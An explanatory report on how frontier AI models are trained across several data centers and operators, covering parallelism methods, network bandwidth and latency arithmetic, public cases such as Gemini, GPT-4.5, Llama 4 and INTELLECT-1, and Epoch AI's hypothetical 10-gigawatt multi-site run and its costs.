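# Training frontier AI models across multiple data centers and operators

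## What does it mean to train one model in several places?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The computation that sets them is called training, and one complete computation is a training run. The model makes predictions about a large body of text, and after each portion a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it takes. A common estimate is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. By this estimate, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, regardless of where the computers are.

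Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for AI such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, and for years they kept all the accelerators for a run in one building. That is changing mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places on any grid can supply. Startups and volunteers, who own no such building, want to train across several places so they can pool the machines they have. Both developments matter to governments. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume frontier training stays in places that are easy to track.

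### One training step

Pretraining, the long first phase of a run, consists of one step that the machines repeat many thousands of times. The step begins with a batch, a sample of the training text. In the forward pass the model reads the batch and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token. A formula turns the gap between those probabilities and the actual text into a single number, the error. The backward pass then goes through the model's layers in reverse and computes, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. All these values together form the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. In its simplest form the update is

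θ ← θ − η·g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the length of the move. Then the next batch goes in. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which by Epoch AI's arithmetic comes to about 235,000 updates.

No single accelerator has enough memory to hold a frontier model, or enough speed to train one in a useful time. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3. Each accelerator processes only part of a batch, but all of them must begin the next step from the same parameters, which depend on the whole batch. They therefore exchange results at every step, and the step ends when the slowest accelerator has delivered its results. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes ordinary training as a sequence of barriers at which one slow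 or failed device holds up all the others. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, even with one owner and uniform hardware.

Two properties of a link decide how long the exchange takes. Bandwidth is the amount of data that the link carries per second, and latency is the delay before the data starts to arrive. Roughly,

time = latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

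Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses the example of a business internet line with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds. The gradient of a model with 560 million parameters, at 16 bits each, is about 9 gigabits, so it takes about a second to send. For DeepSeek-V3, the same line would need about 18 minutes at every training step. The accelerators have little to do during the exchange. Kryś and colleagues calculate that if accelerators compute for four seconds and then spend sixty on the exchange, they work 6.25 percent of the time.

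Extra cables add bandwidth but don't shorten the signal's travel time, which even optical networks cannot eliminate, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* notes. Links inside a rack and links between regions differ by a factor of thousands in both bandwidth and travel time, based on figures from NVIDIA, Avraham and colleagues, and *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025). The campus figures in *CrossPipe* are calculated from the best hardware on sale, and the cloud figures are measured.

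| Link | Bandwidth | Latency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one rack | 14,400 Gb/s per accelerator | under 10 microseconds | NVIDIA; Avraham and colleagues |
| Between buildings on a campus | 800 Gb/s per port | up to 10 microseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Between campuses up to 40 km apart | 200 Gb/s per port | 10–200 microseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Between rented cloud machines in one region | about 11 Gb/s | about 1 millisecond | Chen and colleagues |
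| Between rented cloud machines in different regions | 1.4–5 Gb/s | 30–100 milliseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Between contributors on the public internet | hundreds of megabits per second | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Avraham and colleagues |

The bandwidths are for single connections, and a company that owns the route can lay many side by side.

### Three ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and takes a different share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its share, and the groups then average their gradients. With N equal shares, the average is g = (g₁ + … + g_N) / N. This equals the gradient of the whole batch, so splitting the work doesn't change what the model learns. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, states that the run goes nearly N times faster if the exchange takes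 little time. Each group needs enough memory for all the parameters, and the gradient it sends is about as large as the model. In the basic form of the method, the groups make this exchange once per step.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among accelerators. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication by a large table of parameters. Each accelerator keeps one slice of the table, multiplies the input by it, and combines its partial result with the others. The accelerators repeat this exchange in each layer, on both the forward and backward passes, and can rarely continue computing while they wait. Developers therefore commonly keep tensor parallelism within a single server, according to the design guide *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026).

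Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer, so that one group of accelerators holds the first several layers, another group the next several, and so on. Each group exchanges data only with its neighbors, passing intermediate results (activations) forward and gradients back. To keep all the groups busy, the training program splits each batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. Some accelerators still sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains, which *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) lists as the method's chief drawback.

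Large runs use all three at once. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) gives an example in which 32 accelerators hold two copies of a model. Each copy has four pipeline stages, and four accelerators share the layers of each stage (2 × 4 × 4 = 32). The usual rule is to put the split with the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

Everyone rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites, but there is disagreement over whether to use data or pipeline parallelism there. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta's engineers, in the company's own runs, put data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between the network zones of a building, and tensor parallelism inside a zone. Chen and colleagues argue that pipeline parallelism is generally better over distance, and *GeoTrain* (2026) also favors it. Chen and colleagues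 compare the number of parameters, which governs data-parallel traffic, with the number of activations that cross a pipeline boundary. The parameters outnumber the activations by about 24 to 1 for the largest Llama 3 and by about 182 to 1 for DeepSeek-V3.

That ratio is for one microbatch per copy of the model, but every additional microbatch must also cross the boundary. To test the effect, Li and colleagues restricted the links between two groups of machines to a sixteenth of full bandwidth. For a 17-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, data parallelism across the slow links was 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, 128 in this test, and sends each token through only a few of them, so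 it has many parameters to synchronize for the amount of computing it does.

Data parallelism is probably still the best single way to divide training between sites. Google (with Gemini) and Meta have both used it between buildings. The sites exchange gradients once per step, and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make these exchanges less frequent. But there is a strong case for pipeline parallelism with mixture-of-experts models, which NVIDIA says frontier pretraining has converged on.

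All of this concerns pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a fixed body of text and the copies must share a correction for every batch. In reinforcement learning, a later phase, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the parameters change only after that. Most of the machines therefore need only a fairly recent copy of the model and can be far apart. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues for spreading this phase across the globe for this reason.

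### Who trains, who runs the site, who rents it out

The developer is the organization that trains the model and decides what the accelerators compute. The operator runs a site, including its building, power and machines. A compute provider is an operator that rents accelerators to other organizations. Google is all three, since it trains Gemini, runs data centers and rents out TPUs. Meta was both developer and operator for Llama 4.

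In other cases, the roles belong to different companies. NVIDIA, the developer, trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 accelerators, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Both sites belonged to Oracle's cloud business, which was the operator and compute provider. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also historically left the building of data centers to larger partners. A volunteer who lends a gaming card to a shared run is a small-scale operator but not a compute provider, because nobody rents the card. A rule that requires compute providers to check their customers would therefore not cover the volunteer.

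### Four arrangements

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many locations house the compute and how many parties contribute it. One of the four combinations, many parties with machines in a single place, has no known example. If we also ask whether anyone coordinates the whole run, the known runs fall into four groups.

The simplest arrangement is to train a model at a single site. Li and colleagues report that the roughly 16,000 accelerators used to train Llama 3 were in one data center building. Kryś and colleagues give Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as their example of single-site training.

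A run may also span many sites under one operator. For Llama 4, Meta used more than 100,000 accelerators across several buildings. The NVIDIA test also fits here because Oracle operated both sites, although the developer was a different company. One operator can see all the buildings in such a run, however far apart they are.

In a third arrangement, several operators supply the sites and one coordinator directs the run. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives some idea of who the operators were. It thanks companies such as Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and Arcee AI for compute, along with a couple of dozen contributors listed only by online handles.

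Last, many contributors may train a model with no central controller. The closest example is Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis Research trained with outside volunteers. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards connected over the internet, took part over 40 days and could join or leave at any time. The system split the model into seven pipeline stages, and each contributor's machine held one. They write that "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster," which is true of the training computation but not of the whole system. A single program admits every machine and assigns it a stage, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the run. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. Pluralis-8B comes closer, but it isn't fully decentralized either.

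### "Distributed" and "decentralized"

Writers on this subject don't agree on what "distributed training" and "decentralized training" mean. In engineering, "distributed training" has long meant any training on more than one accelerator, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* still uses it that way. Every large run is distributed in that sense, so Kryś and colleagues proposed a narrower definition. They call training distributed if it uses physically distant pools of compute under a central coordinator, and decentralized if a community provides the compute and no central entity coordinates it. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, which fits the requirement for community-provided compute better than the requirement that there be no central coordinator.

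Epoch AI uses "decentralized" far more broadly. Its article on the power problem applies the word to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run that a single company might spread across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Its later article on training over the internet explicitly uses the narrower meaning. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) distinguishes "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralization to cover both meanings, but its example of the organizational kind is Llama 3, which Meta says it trained in one building. Network engineers have recently begun using "scale-across" for links between buildings, campuses or regions.

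From here on, *multi-site training* means one training run at several sites under one coordinator, whoever operates them. *Multi-operator training* is multi-site training with at least two independent site operators. *Decentralized training* is training on machines from many independent parties with little or no central control. Llama 4's training was multi-site, INTELLECT-1's was multi-operator, and Pluralis-8B's was decentralized, subject to the reservation about its gatekeeper. Training across Epoch AI's 23 linked campuses would be multi-site, despite the article's title.

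## Which leading models have been trained across several data centers?

Google has said it trained several of its Gemini models across more than one data center. OpenAI has made a similar statement about GPT-4.5, and Meta trained Llama 4 across several buildings. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how many sites it used or how far apart they were.

Many claims about training across several data centers rest on indirect evidence. Cloud companies advertise networks that would let a training run span several sites, and analysts infer from construction plans and fiber contracts that someone is using them that way. But a company can own such a network for years before training a model across it.

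### Gemini Ultra

The public record starts in December 2023 with Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained it on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators owned by Google across multiple datacenters." Google installs these chips in groups of 4,096, called superpods. An optical switch in each superpod connects blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange them in about ten seconds. Google kept a few blocks in every superpod as spares.

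Google split the model among the chips inside each superpod and used data parallelism between superpods. Each superpod therefore held at least one complete copy of the model, and the slow links between data centers mainly had to carry gradients. Training was synchronous, with gradients exchanged at every step as usual. The network was fast enough that Google didn't need to make these exchanges less frequent because of the distance. A single program directed the whole run.

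Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Gemini Ultra "was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites," and that Google doesn't disclose the number of locations. He said Google spread the work because space and power limit how many machines fit in one place, and because a run over several sites can survive a power failure at one of them. The second reason fits how Google divided the model, since the other sites still hold complete copies if one loses power. The Gemini Team kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and restored failed parts from an intact one, which helped raise the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85 to 97 percent.

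That 97 percent mostly measures how well Google handled breakdowns. The team counts the time spent on useful new steps, and a step delayed by a slow link still counts as useful. The figure therefore can't show that distance barely slowed training, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

The words "data center" and "site" are also ambiguous. Either could mean a building or a whole campus, and a network between clusters could in principle connect two halls on the same plot. Kurian's remark about power failures suggests that at least some of the sites had separate electricity supplies, though neighboring buildings can have those too. Synchronous training doesn't prove that the sites were close together either, since NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn used data parallelism over about 1,000 kilometers.

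Google hasn't given the number of superpods either, but a rough estimate is possible. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis placed Ultra at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a chart from June 2024. A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second, so a superpod running at its peak for 100 days would perform

4,096 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Real training runs reach only part of the chips' peak speed. At 50 percent of peak, Ultra would have needed about 14 superpods (57,000 chips), and at 30 percent, Epoch AI's usual assumption, about 24 (98,000 chips). This estimate depends on an outside guess about the size of the run, and it does not establish the number of sites, because one data center can hold several superpods.

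*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of where Google's TPUs are located. It describes two regions where Google's AI campuses are close together. In Iowa and Nebraska, three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha are about 24 kilometers (15 miles) from each other, and a fourth is about 80 kilometers away in Lincoln. In Ohio, three campuses surround Columbus, and the one in New Albany already hosted three generations of TPU. If Google trained Ultra within one of these regions, the distances between sites were probably tens of kilometers at most. But *Multi-Datacenter Training* presents no document that places Ultra in either region, and several of the campuses it describes were still under construction in 2024.

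### Gemini 1.5 and 2.5

Google continued the practice with later models. Kryś and colleagues cite Google's report in listing Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centers. They note that the distances between the centers aren't public.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters." Each pod is more than twice the size of the old superpod. The paper again does not give the number of pods or sites, or the distances between sites.

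The Gemini 2.5 report gives more detail about failures. Hardware faults interrupted the run several times an hour. In earlier systems, a fault could stop everything for ten minutes or more while the software waited for healthy machines. For Gemini 2.5, the software dropped the faulty group of chips, lost some tens of seconds, and continued at about 97 percent of full speed until the group recovered. Quick recovery matters for training across several sites because every site and link adds things that can break. One program still monitored the whole system and coordinated the run, wherever the chips were.

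The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run on computation. The Gemini Team attributes the rest about equally to these reconfigurations and to rare cases when the software failed to recover this way. The team doesn't list waiting for another data center as a separate loss. The delay may have been small, or the team may have counted it within the time for each step.

Outside Google, Epoch AI has made a more specific claim about Gemini 2.5. In the main text of its article on AI's power problem, it states that Google split the run across several nearby buildings. It is much more tentative in the article's note, where it writes that it suspects the pods were in two to four buildings close together and gives the New Albany campus as an example.

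The calculation in that note is about the size of the cluster. Epoch AI guesses from the release date that the model took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then divides by what one pod could do in 100 days at 30 percent of its peak speed:

8,960 × 9.18 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This gives roughly 2 to 20 pods, drawing about 20 to 200 megawatts, with a central value of 40 megawatts. The formula uses the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If Google trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs half as fast, the number of pods and the power both double.

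None of this shows where the pods were, but it is plausible that they were in nearby buildings. Patel and his co-authors put the western part of Google's Council Bluffs campus alone at close to 300 megawatts. A cluster in Epoch AI's range would fit on a campus of that size, so Google would have had little need to spread training over hundreds of kilometers to get enough electricity. It might still have done so if the available chips were elsewhere. The evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 was trained in several data centers that were probably close together, though their closeness is an inference.

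### GPT-4.5

*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement of the model, gives few details about the hardware. It states that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on AI supercomputers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later gave a more useful account in a recorded conversation among people who had worked on the model. He said the company needed more compute than it had used for GPT-4, and that this compute "was not available as part of one cluster." An annotated transcript, *GPT 4.5*, records his next words as "We had to go to multicluster training." He also said that OpenAI had to change how its software managed the state of the run, and couldn't have trained the model on exactly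 the same system as GPT-4.

Tootoonchian was responsible for the system, so this statement is good evidence that training GPT-4.5 needed more than one cluster. It is weaker evidence that the clusters were far apart, because a cluster is a set of machines that share a fast network, and one campus, or even one large building, can hold several. Kryś and colleagues use GPT-4.5 as their standard example of training across physically distant sites. They may well be right, but Tootoonchian's statement doesn't establish that the sites were distant.

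*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a technical paper by OpenAI staff and others, describes large training jobs as filling most of a data center, or even several data centers on the same electricity grid. That would be consistent with training across sites in one region, but the paper is about such jobs in general, and American grids cover many states.

Tootoonchian also said that GPT-4.5 was "at the edge" of what OpenAI's system could keep up with, and he named fault tolerance as the first thing needed for another tenfold increase. He wanted the network to work around its faults so that the training program wouldn't have to. Google had reported progress on the same problem with Gemini, and by 2024 Patel and his co-authors considered Google well ahead of its competitors in this respect.

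### Networks built for training across sites

Microsoft has been the most explicit about wanting to join distant data centers. Epoch AI quotes its aim of using a private wide-area network between regions for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions." Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud and AI group, told its 2025 developer conference that this network supported up to 400 terabits per second and that customers could use data centers in several regions as one supercomputer. He didn't name a model that anyone had trained over it.

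The sites include Microsoft's largest AI data centers, the Fairwater facilities in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, believes Microsoft and OpenAI have figured out how to train across data centers. He points to Microsoft's spending, which he puts at more than $10 billion in contracts with fiber companies. In 2024, he and his co-authors described a plan by the two companies to connect very large campuses and run training across the country.

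The size of the fiber contracts is a reasonable sign that the buyers have a use in mind, but training is only one possible use. Cloud companies also move customers' data between regions, copy finished models to the sites that serve them, and shift work when one site is full. The spending doesn't show which of these uses came first, or whether OpenAI has yet trained a released model over the links.

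The size of the largest data centers also reduces the need for a second site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Fairwater Atlanta alone could perform 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. If GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate, 70 such runs would total 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Microsoft had devoted all of Fairwater Atlanta to one model, it could therefore have completed a run nearly three times as large as Grok 4's in about three months. Lee expects the Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

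Google offers something similar with its newer Virgo network, which Google Cloud says can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites as one training cluster. The single-site figure is already larger than the whole fleet estimated above for Gemini Ultra. Google Cloud doesn't name a model trained across several sites on this network.

Meta has described Prometheus, its cluster of about one gigawatt in Ohio, as spanning several data center buildings joined by one network. This continues what the company did with Llama 4. There is an account of how Meta divided the work for Llama 4, but any claim about which models it has trained across the Prometheus buildings would be a guess.

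In December 2025, Epoch AI still described the linked gigawatt sites of Microsoft, Google and others as ones that "could be used" for joint training. It expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run, as long as they can get enough power, and to split a run across regions mainly at around 10 gigawatts. If so, companies are building the links before the training runs that would need them.

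### The leading models of 2026

There appears to be no public statement of how many sites were used to train the leading models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have released in 2026, although these are the models for which the question matters most. Neither their size nor the lack of a statement shows whether each was trained at one site or several.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. Patel and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had effectively stopped publishing their methods for keeping large training runs going through failures, because they considered those methods more valuable than model design. Google's disclosures about Gemini are unusual because many of them concern this kind of engineering.

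The table covers only runs that a developer or a published paper has described, and it leaves out networks without a named model. The NVIDIA run was a test and did not produce a leading model, but it is the only run in the table with a reported number of sites and a reported distance between them.

| Model | Date | Number of sites | Distance | Operator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Google | *Gemini*; Kurian in DCD |
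| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Google | Kryś and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Several clusters, sites undisclosed | Undisclosed | Microsoft | OpenAI; Tootoonchian in *GPT 4.5* |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | One | None | xAI | Kryś and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Several buildings | Between buildings | Meta | Li and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter test | 2025 | Two | About 1,000 km | Oracle | NVIDIA |
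| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed; Epoch AI suspects nearby buildings | Google | *Gemini 2.5*; Epoch AI |

### Has any frontier run crossed operators?

No public document describes two independent operators jointly pretraining a frontier model. The table lists a single operator for every run.

GPT-4.5 is the least certain case. "Azure" identifies the company that provided the compute, but a cloud company can rent buildings or whole clusters from someone else. Patel and his co-authors reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were working with Oracle, Crusoe, CoreWeave and several other firms to get more capacity. Another company could therefore have run one of the clusters behind GPT-4.5, but there is no evidence of this, and OpenAI's statement mentions only Microsoft.

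Anthropic is the developer people most often mention when discussing training across several data centers, because it rents from both Google and Amazon. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that most of the infrastructure for training and serving Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 consists of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Of the two models' developers, only Anthropic is known for using both. Their statement covers infrastructure as a whole and combines training with serving, so it would still be true if Anthropic pretrained on one kind of chip and served customers on the other. It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trains each Claude model on both clouds at once.

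A joint run would also be awkward to build. The two kinds of chip run at different speeds and use different software, and in synchronous training the faster group must wait for the slower one at every step. Anthropic could reduce the wait by giving the slower group a smaller share of each batch, but it avoids these difficulties by giving each cloud a different job.

A developer can place separate jobs, such as research, trial runs or running models for users, with a second provider without any gradients passing between the two companies. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024, which draws on press reports, lists $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users and an estimated $2 billion for research. Some of the training money goes to runs that don't produce a released model. For example, OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5 to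 find problems early.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that large runs will stay in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them, and that a developer would spread its work over many smaller ones mainly to evade a prohibition. If they are right, examples of joint runs are lacking so far because developers have had no motive for them, and this wouldn't be much of a guide to what developers would do under strict rules.

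Developers may already be splitting runs across operators in a less demanding way, without announcing it, by running different phases with different providers. A developer could pretrain a model with one provider, copy the parameters to another, and do reinforcement learning there. The parameters are copied only once, so the providers wouldn't need a fast link between them. Reinforcement learning is also easier than pretraining to spread over several sites. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt cluster to go into reinforcement learning and generating training data, and expects pretraining to be the hardest work to split between distant sites.

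Anthropic and OpenAI both have access to more than one provider, so either could split a model's training between providers today. Neither has published which provider handled which phase of training for a leading model. The only openly documented runs in which independent operators trained one model together produced much smaller models, such as INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters.

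## How do distant sites stay in step over dedicated fiber?

Companies split training runs across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could readily support a one-gigawatt data center but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work." Epoch AI, which quotes him, reports that a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Some companies have avoided this wait by generating their own power, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center that would get more than a gigawatt from off-grid sources.

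Utilities have reasons to prefer several smaller customers to one huge one. After a utility has paid for new lines, demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt, and it's easier to find another buyer for 400 megawatts than for 5 gigawatts. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. The grid has plenty of unused power, but it is scattered. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

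Land and permits also limit what a company can build at one site. For companies that rent their machines, Chen and colleagues note that a cloud provider often can't allocate a large block of accelerators in one region. *GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centers, adds confidentiality as a motive, because some organizations must keep sensitive data out of public clouds.

### Synchronizing after every batch

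The conventional way to train across sites is data parallelism with an exchange after every batch. The sites need not be equally large, because each takes a share of the batch in proportion to its speed. Patel and colleagues give the example of one campus with 100,000 accelerators and another with 75,000, where the second would take about three-quarters as much text as the first. The sites then combine their gradients in a weighted average:

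g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_M g_M

where M is the number of sites and each weight w is the site's share of the batch. As with equal shares, this matches the gradient of the whole batch, apart from tiny rounding differences, so distance affects only the speed of training.

The sites sum gradients mostly locally to reduce traffic on the long links. NVIDIA uses three steps. First, the accelerators at each site sum their gradients, leaving each accelerator with the total for one slice of the parameters. Each accelerator then exchanges its slice with its counterpart at the other site. Finally, the accelerators at each site share the finished slices until every copy of the model is complete. The long link carries one gradient per site in each direction, however many copies of the model the site holds.

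Sites can do part of the exchange while they compute. A site can send the last layer's gradient while the backward pass is still working on the earlier layers, and NVIDIA's software cuts the gradient into chunks to allow this. If the computation lasts long enough to cover the whole exchange, the accelerators hardly wait.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run

To find out whether this could work at the largest scale, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt pretraining run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to an existing gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects them. The plant with the most spare power, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of its maximum annual output. Epoch AI doesn't expect these plants to be available, and uses them only to show roughly where spare power is.

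The power determines the size of the run. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators needs about 196 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, so 10 gigawatts is enough for about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million accelerators. Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent of peak for 100 days, the racks perform

51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

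Epoch AI rounds this to 5 × 10²⁸, a hundred times its estimate for Grok 4.

The size of the run then determines the size of the model. Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 500 tokens per active parameter (one used to process a given token). Training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run has enough compute for 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also assumes 18 total parameters for every active one, as in DeepSeek-V3, which makes 72 trillion. The sites have to synchronize all 72 trillion, although each token uses only 4 trillion.

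The next quantity is the number of synchronizations. Larger batches mean fewer of them, but there is a limit to how large a batch can usefully be. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, further text adds little accuracy. Work by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolates from their results to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest. This gives

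2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5 percent to training time, or about a quarter of a second per batch.

The exchange has to fit within that limit. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so the propagation delay around the ring is

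4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total. Each site passes partial sums to its two neighbors until every site has the complete gradient, and every link carries roughly one full gradient in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that is

72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

Links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) send this in about 190 milliseconds. Propagation delay brings the total for one synchronization to about 220 milliseconds. If no synchronization overlapped with computation, 1.8 million of them would add about four and a half days to the 100-day run.

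Most of the 220 milliseconds comes from the amount of data, and only about a tenth from the distance. Doubling the length of the ring would add 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is therefore the assumption that matters most, and 6 Pbps is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. In 2024, Patel and his co-authors thought 5 Pbps was a reasonable near-term assumption between campuses in one region, but only 1 Pbps between regions. At 1 Pbps, sending the gradient would take 1.15 seconds, nearly a quarter of the time per batch, and the run would last almost 125 days unless much of the exchange overlapped with computation.

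Patel and his co-authors nevertheless expected latency to be the bigger limit in the long term, because adding fiber to an open trench costs little. They calculated that a round trip between the American coasts takes 43 milliseconds and judged that this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Based on Epoch AI's numbers, this looks too pessimistic for very large runs, since 43 milliseconds once every 4.8 seconds is less than 1 percent of the time.

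Latency is a bigger problem when batches take less time. If a batch took a tenth of a second, the same 43 milliseconds would be nearly half of it. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber manufacturer Corning, examines much smaller runs, with models of 13 and 175 billion parameters on up to 8,192 accelerators at two data centers 0.3 to 1,000 kilometers apart. According to the study, latency over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the overlap between computation and communication. The study also simulates hollow-core fiber, in which light travels faster than in glass. Epoch AI considers ordinary fiber fast enough for its larger run.

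### The cost of the network

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the developer buries new cable along major highways. The network rows add up to the total below them, and the last two rows give the cost of the data centers the network connects.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the cable | 4,800 km at about $53,000 per km | About $255 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km at about $6,700 per km for 120 pairs of fibers | About $32 million |
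| Switches | About 240 at each of 23 sites | About $120 million |
| **Whole network** | | **About $410 million** |
| Data center construction | 10 GW at about $9 million per megawatt | About $90 billion |
| Servers | 51,000 racks at about $3 million each | About $150 billion |

The network adds less than half a percent to the cost of construction. That estimate is probably too low, because Epoch AI doesn't list the transceivers that convert data into light and back. At its assumed 800 gigabits per second per channel, a 6 Pbps link has 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, so the ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. The whole network would still cost less than 5 percent as much as the buildings.

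Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid splitting a run, but Epoch AI gives several others. Every link is one more thing that can fail. Saving the state of the run and scheduling the work become more complicated. The developer has to deal with different permitting rules and find skilled workers in many places, and a cable that crosses state lines needs its own permits. A single campus also allows a wider choice of training methods, because any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If a new method needed much more communication, a developer with 23 scattered sites might not be able to use it.

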